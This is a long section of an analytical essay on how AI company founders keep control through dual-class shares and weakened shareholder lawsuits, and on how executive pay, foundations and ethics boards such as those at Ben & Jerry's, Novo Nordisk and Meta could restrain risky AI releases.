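In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.4% of Meta and had about 60.6% of its votes. If his shares carry ten votes each and all others, including any he sells, carry one, then owning 9.1% of the company is enough for a majority of the votes. He could therefore sell almost a third of his stake without losing his majority.

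That month Meta announced new non-voting Class C shares to raise money for AI without reducing Zuckerberg's control. Shareholders will receive one Class C share for each share they already own, and CNA reported that trading should begin in January 2027. A special committee of the board proposed sunset provisions that would take effect if Zuckerberg died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his ownership. He indicated that he would not support them, or any large share issue that reduced his voting control.

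The committee did secure a separate agreement under which Zuckerberg and some of the people to whom he may transfer shares can freely sell only 20% of their Class C shares at once. Restrictions on the rest are meant to stop him from cashing out without also giving up votes. Independent directors could therefore limit how he used his control, but not how long he kept it. Meta's other shareholders had no vote on the plan because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

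Zuckerberg wanted to give away most of his wealth without losing control of Facebook. In June 2016, its shareholders approved non-voting shares for that purpose, as Griffith (2016) reported in *Facebook Investors Approve Mark Zuckerberg's Three-Class Share Structure*. Investors sued, and he dropped the plan in 2017. He explained that the share price had risen so far that he could fund his giving and keep control for another 20 years without the new shares, according to VOL.AT's *Facebook-Chef Zuckerberg lenkt im Streit mit Investoren ein*. The lawsuit may have restrained him, but he lost little by dropping the plan.

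### Musk at SpaceX

Elon Musk has more control over SpaceX, which owns xAI, than Zuckerberg has over Meta. By November 2026 he had about 85% of the votes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. Some of those votes come from share awards he can already vote but has not yet earned.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its June share offering, describes a second source of control. Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Voting as a separate class, Class B holders elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. The 9.1% minimum therefore does not apply at SpaceX. Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board if he kept a majority of the Class B shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel warn that he could then control the company while bearing very little of the cost of his decisions.

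At SpaceX, only a vote of Class B holders can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. In an ordinary controlled company, the board can dismiss the chief executive, though the controller can then replace the directors. OpenAI's directors used a similar power to dismiss Altman, but SpaceX's directors lack it. Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that a provision like SpaceX's is "not common", because controllers usually rely on their power to replace the board.

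SpaceX also planned to use the exemptions that stock exchanges give controlled companies, including exemptions from the requirements for a majority of independent directors and fully independent pay and nomination committees. A study described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that letting controlled companies opt out of board reforms harms investors. Independent directors may therefore do some good even where a controller can replace them, although much less than elsewhere.

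SpaceX's charter leaves Musk free to compete with the company and to take certain business opportunities elsewhere. He could, for example, direct an AI acquisition to another of his businesses without offering it to SpaceX. The company argues that his large stake gives him a financial reason to want it to succeed, but acknowledges that he can sell after the restrictions on early sales expire.

### Page and Brin at Alphabet

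Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet only when they vote together. Each has a little over a quarter of the votes, so neither can elect a board alone, and if the two disagreed, other shareholders would decide. Because each needs someone else's support, this arrangement is a little safer than control by one person. Anthropic's seven founders also share control, through a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters.

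Google, now part of Alphabet, announced non-voting shares in 2012, before Meta did. Shareholders sued, and Google settled in 2013. Under the settlement, the company could no longer waive or change an existing agreement restricting the founders' share transfers without approval from a committee of at least two independent directors. Google also agreed to compensate holders of the new shares if those shares traded more than 1% below the voting shares over the first year. The lawsuit won money and a procedural check, but the founders kept control.

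### Delaware, Texas and the right to sue

Shareholder lawsuits have been the main outside restraint on controlling shareholders, but legal changes since 2025 have weakened this restraint. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, changed its rules on controllers' transactions after Musk and Zuckerberg both threatened to move companies elsewhere, according to Renta.

On the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, critics of the change said that a controller who wants to make a conflicted deal now needs approval from only two independent directors, whom the controller can select for that purpose. They said courts can then do little to review the deal, and other shareholders can't vote to block it. Freeze-outs, in which a controller buys out all the other shareholders, are an exception. Bebchuk and Hamdani had urged Delaware to defer only to directors whom public investors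 helped choose, but the state gave more weight to directors whom the controller chooses.

The new law also narrows the definition of a controller to exclude anyone with less than a third of the votes. Musk had about 22% of Tesla in 2016, when it bought SolarCity, a solar company in which he held a similar stake. Shareholders argued that he controlled Tesla through his ties to directors and his domineering style. Under the 2025 rules, that argument would fail at the outset.

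Supporters of the change can cite the outcomes of some of the old cases. Tesla's directors settled the SolarCity claims for $60 million, but the courts upheld the acquisition after years of litigation. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, spent more than five years defending Oracle's purchase of another company in which he had a large stake, and also won. Such cases are expensive, and fear of them may stop some deals that would benefit everyone. But the same fear may also lead controllers to negotiate fair terms, an effect that doesn't show up in a count of verdicts.

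The dispute over Musk's pay at Tesla was the most prominent test of Delaware's courts. Judge Kathaleen McCormick twice struck down an award worth about $55 billion, finding that it was excessive and that the directors had not approved it independently. The state's Supreme Court left the finding of a breach of duty in place but let Musk have the award, according to JawaPos' *Musk Siapkan Merger SpaceX-Tesla, Zuckerberg Ubah Struktur Saham Meta Hadapi Gugatan Investor*. As with the inspectors general whom Trump dismissed, the finding did the leader very little harm because the court did not undo what he had gained.

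Musk moved the legal homes of Tesla and SpaceX to Texas, which lets listed companies restrict lawsuits much further. At SpaceX, shareholders need at least 3% of the shares to bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers. At the offering price, 3% was worth about $53 billion. A federal district court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company, although SpaceX acknowledges that further challenges are possible.

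A shareholder who meets the threshold still has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers; carelessness is not enough. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, shareholders also need 3% of the voting shares and must canvass the holders of 67% of the votes.

SpaceX's bylaws send disputes to a specialised Texas court or to arbitration and forbid class actions, in which many investors sue together. Lawyers told Law360 (*SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*) that somebody would certainly challenge these untested rules and that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

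A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would test the restraints that remain on a controlling shareholder. In October 2026 Musk disclosed that both boards had set up special committees to examine a merger, and said that his conflict of interest barred him from their discussions. He then endorsed the merger publicly, which worried some of the people involved, according to The Korea Times' *Musk's public endorsement of SpaceX-Tesla deal may throw a wrench in talks* (2026). In the SolarCity case, shareholders had cited his public support for that deal as evidence that it was unfair.

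The companies had not agreed on any terms by November. Barclays analysts estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes. He now has about 20% of Tesla's votes, so Tesla's other shareholders would lose their power to outvote him. Texas lets a company ask a court at the start of such a deal to confirm that the committee's members are independent, and anyone who disputed that later would need new facts. Tesla's shareholders would therefore have to raise most of their doubts about the committee before they knew what it had agreed to.

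## How executive pay encourages or limits risk

A board that cannot easily dismiss a leader may still be able to change what the leader stands to gain. Boards usually do this by paying executives in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2023), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, examined chief executives' pay at 97 of the largest American companies in 2020. The median package was worth about $21 million, and at the median company 91% of the pay depended on performance goals.

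Paying managers in shares addresses the principal–agent problem between managers and owners. A manager on a fixed salary gains little if a bold decision succeeds and may lose their job if it fails, whereas a manager with a large shareholding gains and loses with the other owners.

### When outsiders bear the harm

Making an executive think like an owner protects the public only if the owners bear the harm their company causes. Suppose an executive owns a share *k* of a company worth *V* and is considering a risky step, such as releasing a model before the safety tests are finished. The step has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe that destroys the company, and otherwise adds *g* to its value. The executive expects to gain

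*k[(1 − p)g − pV]*

If the catastrophe has a total cost of *H*, society as a whole expects

*(1 − p)g − pH*

The two differ because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Any harm beyond *V* falls on other people.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could gain $200 billion, but with a 5% chance of a catastrophe whose total cost is $10 trillion. In billions of dollars, the bracketed expression for the executive is 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 1,000, or +$140 billion. The result for society is 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 10,000, or −$310 billion.

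| Chance of catastrophe | Expected result for all shareholders | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$188 billion | +$98 billion |
| 5% | +$140 billion | −$310 billion |
| 10% | +$80 billion | −$820 billion |
| 20% | −$40 billion | −$1,840 billion |

With these numbers, society should refuse the step once the chance of catastrophe passes about 2%, but shareholders should refuse only above about 17%. Between those thresholds, an executive who acts in the shareholders' interest will take a gamble that harms everyone else.

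A larger stake strengthens the wrong incentive, because *k* multiplies the whole bracket without changing its sign. At a 5% risk, an executive with 0.1% of the company expects to gain $140 million from the gamble, and a founder with 10% expects $14 billion. Options create an even worse incentive. If an executive holds only new options to buy shares at today's price, they would pay nothing after a catastrophe, but they would also pay nothing if the share price stayed the same. Ignoring what the options might have earned without the gamble, the executive expects to gain from it at any risk below 100%.

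The example leaves out benefits to customers, which could exceed the company's own gain and make society's result positive. It also omits the executive's conscience and the chance that the catastrophe would hurt the executive too. Nobody knows the true values of *p* or *H* for an AI release, but the gap between the two results exists whenever a company could do more damage than it is worth.

### Deferring pay and taking it back

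A bonus paid in December rewards an executive for a June release, even if harm from that release appears two years later. Companies can hold back part of the pay for several years, or reserve the right to recover it after the executive has received it (a clawback).

The 2008 financial crisis is the main source of evidence for deferring pay. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated that the top five executives had received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and the two investment banks' collapse in 2008. The executives lost a great deal on the shares they still held, but they kept that money. Deferring their pay for longer would have put more of it at risk.

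Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied a larger group of banks, with less encouraging results. Banks whose chief executives had incentives closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares beforehand and lost heavily, which suggests that many did not see the crisis coming. Pay influences leaders through their own estimate of the risk, so a penalty that applies only after a catastrophe will barely deter a founder who sincerely puts the chance of one at one in a thousand.

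The penalty would also have to be very large. Let *D* be the deferred pay an executive would forfeit after a catastrophe. The gamble stops being worthwhile when

*pD > k[(1 − p)g − pV]*

An executive with 0.01% of the company in the example holds shares worth $100 million and expects to gain $14 million from the gamble. At a 5% risk, *D* would have to exceed $280 million (14 ÷ 0.05), almost three times the value of the shares. For a founder with 10%, *D* would have to exceed $280 billion.

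Penalising broken rules requires much less deferred pay to be at stake. Suppose the executive forfeits that pay for releasing a model without the required tests, whether or not harm follows, and has a 50% chance of being caught. The same executive then needs only $28 million at stake ($14 million ÷ 0.5). This penalty also applies before a catastrophe, when it can still help, and its effect doesn't depend on whether the executive believes in the danger.

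American law does not require companies to go that far. Stock exchange rules require listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay after certain corrections to their accounts. The cover of Microsoft's annual report (2026) has a box for declaring whether a correction required a review of incentive pay for possible recovery. A reckless release would not trigger the rule if the company's accounts were accurate, so a company that wants to recover pay for recklessness has to write its own policy.

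Boards can use such policies if they want to. Wells Fargo's board took back about $69 million from John Stumpf, the bank's former chief executive, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run its branches, after employees opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The board acted only after regulators had fined the bank and the scandal was public. Directors who are friendly with the executive have little reason to act sooner, so a company could let a safety committee or an outside arbitrator decide whether to take back pay.

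### Paying executives like lenders

Pensions and some other deferred pay are debts that the company owes the executive, which economists call "inside debt". An executive with a large unsecured pension resembles a lender, who gains nothing extra if a gamble succeeds but may lose a lot if the company fails. In the formula, the pension works like *D*, with the advantage that no director has to decide to take it away.

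Sundaram and Yermack (2007), in *Pay Me Later*, studied chief executives' pensions at 237 large companies. Annual increases in pension rights made up about 10% of total pay, and about 13% for executives aged 61 to 65. Executives with stronger debt incentives ran their companies more conservatively. This correlation may not be causal, because cautious people may prefer pensions, and executives hold more of their wealth in pensions as they age.

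Investors seem to expect executives who hold a lot of inside debt to take less risk. Wei and Yermack found that when companies first had to disclose these holdings in detail, bond prices rose and share prices fell at companies where the holdings were large. Srivastav, Armitage and Hagendorff found that inside debt also made bank executives less inclined to shift risk onto creditors.

In *Inside Debt*, Edmans and Liu (2011) explain why inside debt, which is money the company owes an executive, may work better than a bonus for staying solvent. The executive loses the whole bonus if the company goes bankrupt, however much is left, but recovers more of the debt when more is left. An executive with inside debt therefore still has reason to limit the damage once the company is in trouble. Edmans and Liu find that giving an executive equal proportions of the company's shares and debt, such as 1%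 of each, is usually inefficient. To encourage effort, most companies should give the executive a larger proportion of their shares than of their debt.

Not all deferred pay has these effects. As *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* points out, executives may be able to invest deferred pay in shares or withdraw it before they retire, and companies partly fund and secure some ordinary pensions. An AI company would have to rule out such arrangements for deferred pay to restrain its executives.

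A bigger problem is that inside debt makes an executive care about lenders, who are not the people most at risk from AI. Lenders can also protect themselves. *How Executive Compensation Affects Firms’ Choice of Financing* (2017) describes how they charge more or impose stricter conditions when dealing with risk-taking executives. Shareholders bear that cost, so they have a selfish reason to approve more cautious pay. People who might suffer from an AI accident can't charge the company more for the risk. Unless the law makes the company pay for that harm or insure against it, shareholders have no similar reason to protect them.

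### Bonuses for safety

A company could instead pay executives for making its products safer. Few companies have done this for AI, but many have tied bonuses to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as lower carbon emissions or fewer workplace accidents. Bebchuk and Tallarita found such goals at 52.6% of the companies they studied. Only about a quarter of those companies disclosed the weight of the goals, and at most of these it was between 1.5% and 3% of the chief executive's pay.

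A bonus worth 3% of a $21 million package is $630,000. The executive who owned 0.01% of the hypothetical company expected to gain $14 million from the gamble, so losing the entire bonus would hardly matter.

Bebchuk and Tallarita mainly object that outsiders cannot tell whether executives earned the money. They say outsiders need a clear goal, the actual result and enough context to judge how hard the goal was. Only nine companies reported results, and only one, the electricity company Exelon, provided all three. It rewarded executives for shorter and less frequent power cuts, and published its targets, its results for earlier years and a comparison with other companies. The chemical company Dow set a target of 28.4% women in its workforce and reported reaching 28.1%, but did not disclose the starting figure, so readers could not tell whether the target was ambitious.

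Executives usually meet their ESG goals. In *ESG Overperformance*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) found that only 6 of 247 companies (2%) reported missing all of their ESG targets, while executives missed all of their financial targets 22% of the time. The companies that met their ESG targets did not improve their ESG scores, and shareholders were more likely to oppose pay plans with ESG targets. Both findings suggest that the targets were too easy. However, Bebchuk and Tallarita cite a report by pay consultants in which executives were somewhat less successful at meeting ESG goals than financial ones.

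The results are better for goals that a company can measure precisely. Michaely (2024), in *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, found that companies with explicit pay targets performed better on measures such as emissions. For vaguer goals such as community engagement, leaving the judgement to the board could work better than using a formula. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review, cites a study by Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein in which companies that tied pay to climate goals later cut their emissions, with no detectable effect on operating performance or share price.

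Some AI safety work is easy to measure, such as whether staff completed the required tests or how quickly they fixed a known security flaw, but the chance of a catastrophe is not. In the example, an executive who took the gamble would still receive a bonus for avoiding catastrophe 95% of the time. Economists also warn that paying for what is measurable draws effort away from everything else. Bebchuk and Tallarita note that a company can meet an emissions goal by selling its dirtiest plants to someone who keeps running them. An AI executive whose bonus depends on few reported incidents could earn it by discouraging reports.

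These problems are a reason to pay for completed safety work, checked by an outside body, and to reward staff for reporting incidents rather than for having few. Even then, the bonus would have to be much larger than usual to compete with the incentive from the executive's shares.

### Security and pay at Microsoft

The link between executive pay and security can be small, as it is at Microsoft, which sells AI services and holds a stake in OpenAI. After serious security breaches, Microsoft first used security as a factor in executives' pay in its 2025 financial year, according to GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars*. Chief executive Satya Nadella received a cash bonus of $9.56 million. According to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, that bonus was based 70% on financial results and 30% on operational performance, and the board rated his operational performance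 at 151.67% of target.

Those figures imply that the operational part came to about $3.4 million. Even if all of it had depended on security, that would have been only about 3.5% of Nadella's pay. Nearly all the rest came from share awards that depend on Microsoft's long-term performance. The next year his pay fell by about $6 million to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributed the fall to weaker revenue from the Xbox games business. But his cash bonus rose to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*.

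Staff may still have inferred from the link what their chief executive considered important. Pay is also more likely to influence Nadella than the chief executives of the other companies, because he is a hired manager whose board sets his pay and can dismiss him. Microsoft could strengthen the incentive by putting some of the share awards at risk if there is a serious security failure.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

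The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's seven founders pledged in the company's listing documents to give 80% of their personal shares in it to charity. Dario Amodei was paid nearly $18 million for 2025, mostly in shares and options, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, was paid $16.4 million.

For a founder who cares only about personal wealth, the pledge cuts *k* by four-fifths. If the founder owned 1% of the company in the example, the expected gain from the gamble would fall from $1.4 billion to $280 million. That gain is still positive, so a purely selfish founder would still take the gamble, but a founder with moral doubts would give up less money by declining it.

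A founder who cares about the charities may feel no such change, because a higher share price means more money for the charities. Anthropic's founders also have reason to watch the share price to keep control, since a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in the group that votes the founders' special share. The pledge is good evidence that they do not want to spend the money on themselves, but much weaker evidence of how they would weigh safety against a chance to shape the technology. People who want to do good may value that chance very highly.

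### Altman's missing shares

Sam Altman holds no direct shares in OpenAI. He told *Vanity Fair* that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). His reported salary is about $76,000. In the formula his *k* is almost zero, so he has little direct financial reason to take the gamble. He would also lose little money if OpenAI's share price collapsed.

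Altman's wealth comes largely from outside investments, including stakes in the social media company Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the fusion energy company Helion, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake*. He could gain if OpenAI gave one of these companies a generous deal. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's planned share listing to bring closer scrutiny of such conflicts. Altman's colleagues have different incentives from his. Earlier in 2026, NDTV Profit valued OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's stake in the company at nearly $30 billion.

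Altman now regrets refusing shares and says the decision made people trust him less. That reaction is reasonable, because outsiders have to guess what motivates a leader who isn't working for money. When his interviewer suggested power, Altman replied that this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted to do the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. He also said OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price. Having no shares makes that promise easier to keep, but it does not restrain someone who believes the mission requires OpenAI to build the most powerful AI first.

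### Musk's milestone awards

Elon Musk's pay at Tesla rewards growth on an unusual scale. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award of up to about 424 million shares, worth roughly $1 trillion if he earns all of it. To earn all twelve parts of the award, he must raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets such as delivering a million humanoid robots.

An award like this works much like an option. Musk gets nothing from it whether Tesla's value stands still or a gamble destroys the company. Requiring him to meet the targets over several years discourages tricks that briefly raise the share price, but the targets reward size and output, with no comparable reward for safety. His existing shares expose him to the company's losses but, as the formula shows, not to the losses of people outside it.

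One reason Musk has given for wanting the award is influence rather than money. In October 2025 he told investors that he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla without a strong influence over it, and worried that shareholders might remove him. The award offers him the votes he says he wants. His SpaceX awards already give him voting power before he delivers the results needed to earn them.

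Boards could separate pay from voting power by granting stock awards in non-voting shares, or in shares that carry no extra votes until the leader has earned them. They could also make the leader's job, rather than pay, depend on following safety rules. A leader who mainly wants power has most to fear from losing it, so the strength of a pay plan depends on whether anyone can take away the leader's job or votes.

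## Oversight bodies and foundations: what gives them power

Companies sometimes ask a body other than their usual shareholders, directors and managers to check their leaders. Some of these bodies are expert councils that can only advise, such as the AI ethics council that Google closed in 2019 about a week after announcing it. Others are foundations with enough votes to replace the board. In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the board of the drug company Novo Nordisk within a month.

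### Five features of an oversight body

Most of the difference comes from who appoints the members, who can remove them, who pays them, what the company must tell them, and what they can decide alone. Appointment affects how much members care about stopping overreach (*b* in the overseer's calculation). Removal and pay affect what they risk by trying (*c*). Information determines whether they find out about overreach, and the power to decide alone raises their chance of stopping it (*s*).

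An oversight body can fail because of one weak feature. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which could have refused to approve the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Enron paid it millions, Andersen approved the accounts, and both firms collapsed. They also cite the American aviation regulator, which could ground any aircraft but let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. By contrast, NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could endanger astronauts.

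Strength in some features of an oversight body doesn't compensate for weakness in another. Suppose a body stops a dangerous decision only if its members care enough to object, do not fear dismissal, do not fear for their funding, hear about the decision in time and have the power to block it. If, to use invented numbers, each condition independently holds 90% of the time, the body stops 0.9⁵, or 59%, of dangerous decisions. If the company tells it about only one in ten, that falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. Guaranteeing the other four conditions would raise this only to 10%, but telling the body about half of the decisions would raise it to 33%.

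In practice, the features of an oversight body affect one another. A leader who can dismiss members can also punish them for asking questions, so members with weak protection from removal tend to learn less.

### Foundations that control companies

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that controls a business. It has no shareholders, and its board usually chooses most of its new members. Such foundations control several large Danish companies, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The foundation can replace the company's directors, but the company's managers cannot dismiss the foundation's board.

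The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and several co-authors found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other companies, with broadly similar financial performance. This suggests that a company can prosper without profit-seeking owners in charge. It is weaker evidence that foundation ownership makes companies last longer, because founders may have been more likely to leave healthy companies to a foundation. A foundation that refuses to sell also prevents takeovers, so its company may survive as a separate company even if it is badly managed.

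Lower turnover among managers could reflect patience or lax oversight. A foundation that shares its leaders with the company is partly overseeing itself, and Thomsen and the American law professor Henry Hansmann found that companies tended to do better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's board.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of the shares. In 2025, after the company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation wanted to replace more directors, and sooner, than the board did. In October the company announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would leave. In November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, to chair the company as well.

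The foundation did not need a scandal or a lawsuit to get its way, and no independent director could resist it. But its complaint was commercial, and afterwards one man chaired both the foundation and the company. Hansmann and Thomsen's results give reason to avoid that closeness.

The Danish record is also a poor guide to whether a foundation would sacrifice profit. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund research and good causes, and that the second task requires a steady flow of money from the company. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey similarly uses its income to support a school. Both bodies want roughly what other investors want, whereas a foundation meant to restrain an AI company may have to block something profitable.

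### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board whose purpose could conflict with profit. Nine of the board's eleven directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever appointed the other two.

The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity". Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff ultimately answered.

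For two decades both sides kept their disputes private. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the chief executive proposed closing it in 2008.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in what the company called the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Israeli law did not let the local licensee, Avi Zinger, refuse to sell there while selling in Israel, and the company announced that it would not renew his licence. The chief executive had the company add to the announcement a promise to stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors objected and told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect their position, but they did not control the company's website.

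Politicians and investors criticised Unilever, and at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end. The settlement made him the owner of the business, with permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The directors sued Unilever and settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, unless Unilever reasonably objected to her choices. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. The settlement soon led to new disputes. An arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choice of recipients, and in November 2024 the board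 sued again. It accused Unilever of blocking donations and social media posts and of threatening to dismantle the board, which Unilever denied.

In December 2025 Unilever finished separating its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum then limited the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's to nine years in office, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose more directors. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes, and the lawsuit was still pending in May.

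The directors had unusually strong protection in appointment and removal, but they depended on the owner for almost everything else. They alleged in their lawsuit that Unilever had refused to pay them. They could object to a use of the brand, but they could not stop the owner from giving part of it away before a court could rule. The rules on appointment and removal also protected them only as long as the owner could not rewrite those rules. If the courts accept Magnum's term limits, the directors will have been protected from removal only because the owner had chosen not to change the rules.

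### Whether investors should be able to remove a guardian

Fried and Reiter use this case to warn that mission guardians can also do too much. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff often own shares. But Fried and Reiter argue that a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to design pay that reliably rewards progress towards it, and that no outsider can dismiss guardians who appoint themselves. Such guardians may cause investors large losses and still set back their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk". They count the OpenAI directors' dismissal of Altman in 2023 as a second example, because he returned and most of those directors lost their seats.

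How much the board cost Unilever is less clear. Fried and Reiter cite a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value, but acknowledge that the company reported disappointing results around the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when other events could also have moved the price. She puts the states' sales at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion at the time. Unilever's chief executive announced in 2022 that he would retire, but he had also failed that year to buy the drug company GSK's consumer health business. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes covered in the paper with Reiter.

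The claim that the guardians defeated their own purpose has better support, but it rests on only two cases, and there is another possible explanation for what happened in them. In both, the guardians took a dramatic step and other people undid it, because the owner controlled the business at Ben & Jerry's and the staff could leave OpenAI. More powerful guardians might have cost investors more but achieved what they wanted. Someone who thinks the guardians were right could therefore conclude that they had too little power.

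Fried and Reiter see an investor override, or "kill switch", as a partial solution. At Anthropic, for example, a large enough majority of shareholders can end the trust's power. Fried told Gioino that guardians who fear removal will back off if investors strongly object. He and Reiter accept that the override also makes the guardians less able to protect the public.

One objection is that such a guardian may fail when people most need it. In the earlier example of a risky release, society lost on average once the chance of catastrophe passed about 2%, but shareholders lost only above about 17%. A guardian adds protection only between those two figures, and in that range shareholders who care only about their returns have a reason to vote the guardian out.

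An override would be less of a threat if investors did not know about a blocked release, struggled to assemble the required majority or cared about the harm themselves. A company could also weaken the threat by making removal take effect six months after the vote and letting the guardian's decisions stand in the meantime. Investors could then get rid of a guardian who had become a permanent nuisance, but not quickly enough to force through next week's release. The company could also require an outside arbitrator to confirm that the guardian had acted in bad faith or outside its powers. That would protect a guardian who was merely costly, although investors would probably demand a better price in return.

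Fried and Reiter also doubt that a guardian at one or two companies does the public much good, since rivals without guardians can take up whatever projects it blocks. This objection is strongest when several companies are about equally advanced. If one company is well ahead, even a few months' delay gives others time to prepare.

### Councils at technology companies

Technology companies have usually preferred oversight bodies with much less power than the board of Ben & Jerry's. In March 2019, Google announced a council of outside advisers on AI ethics. Google had picked the members and could end the council as soon as it became embarrassing. Employees petitioned to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also controversial. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, and Google shut the council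 down.

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board but never made the membership public. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory two years later. The founders of Ben & Jerry's had a stronger bargaining position because their buyer accepted the independent board as part of the sale, whereas Google already owned DeepMind when its leaders sought independence.

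Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an ethics board for about three years. The board normally met twice a year, and members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board about them. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project within days amid the public outcry, so even advisers with no veto can put pressure on a company by resigning. But they can resign only once, and Axon's board then had only two members left to object to the company's next plan.

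Meta's Oversight Board has more formal independence. Meta created a trust, appointed the trustees and funded it several years in advance. The trust's company contracts with the board's members, who serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. The trustees can dismiss a member for misconduct but not for a decision about content.

Meta agreed to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, but the board can only recommend changes to Meta's general policies. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Months later, the board criticised the announcement as hasty but could not reverse the changes. The board also does not decide whether Meta releases an AI model.

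| Body | Who appoints members | Who can remove them | Who pays | What it learns | What it can decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Mostly its existing board | Its board, or the state for misconduct | The foundation, from investment income | Much of what the company's directors know, through shared members | Most of the company's board |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board, before the 2025 changes | Its independent directors | Its independent directors | The owner | Mostly what the company's managers report | Whether some uses of the brand may go ahead |
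| Google's 2019 council | Google | Google | Nobody | What Google shares | Nothing |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, later the board and trustees | The trustees, for misconduct | A trust that Meta funds in advance | What Meta and the parties to a case supply | Whether particular posts stay up |

### Choices in designing an ethics board

A company that wants an ethics board with more influence has to decide the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, voting rules and resources. The board could advise executives, interpret the company's principles, review models before release or watch for extreme risks. The board could also choose some of the company's directors, which would give it influence over the people who can dismiss the chief executive.

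An internal board of employees usually has more information than an external board but is less independent, because executives can dismiss its members or close it. An external board's powers are usually easier to enforce if they are written into the company's charter or attached to a special class of shares than if they rest on a contract. If the company breaks a contract with the board, a court may award compensation without ordering the company to obey.

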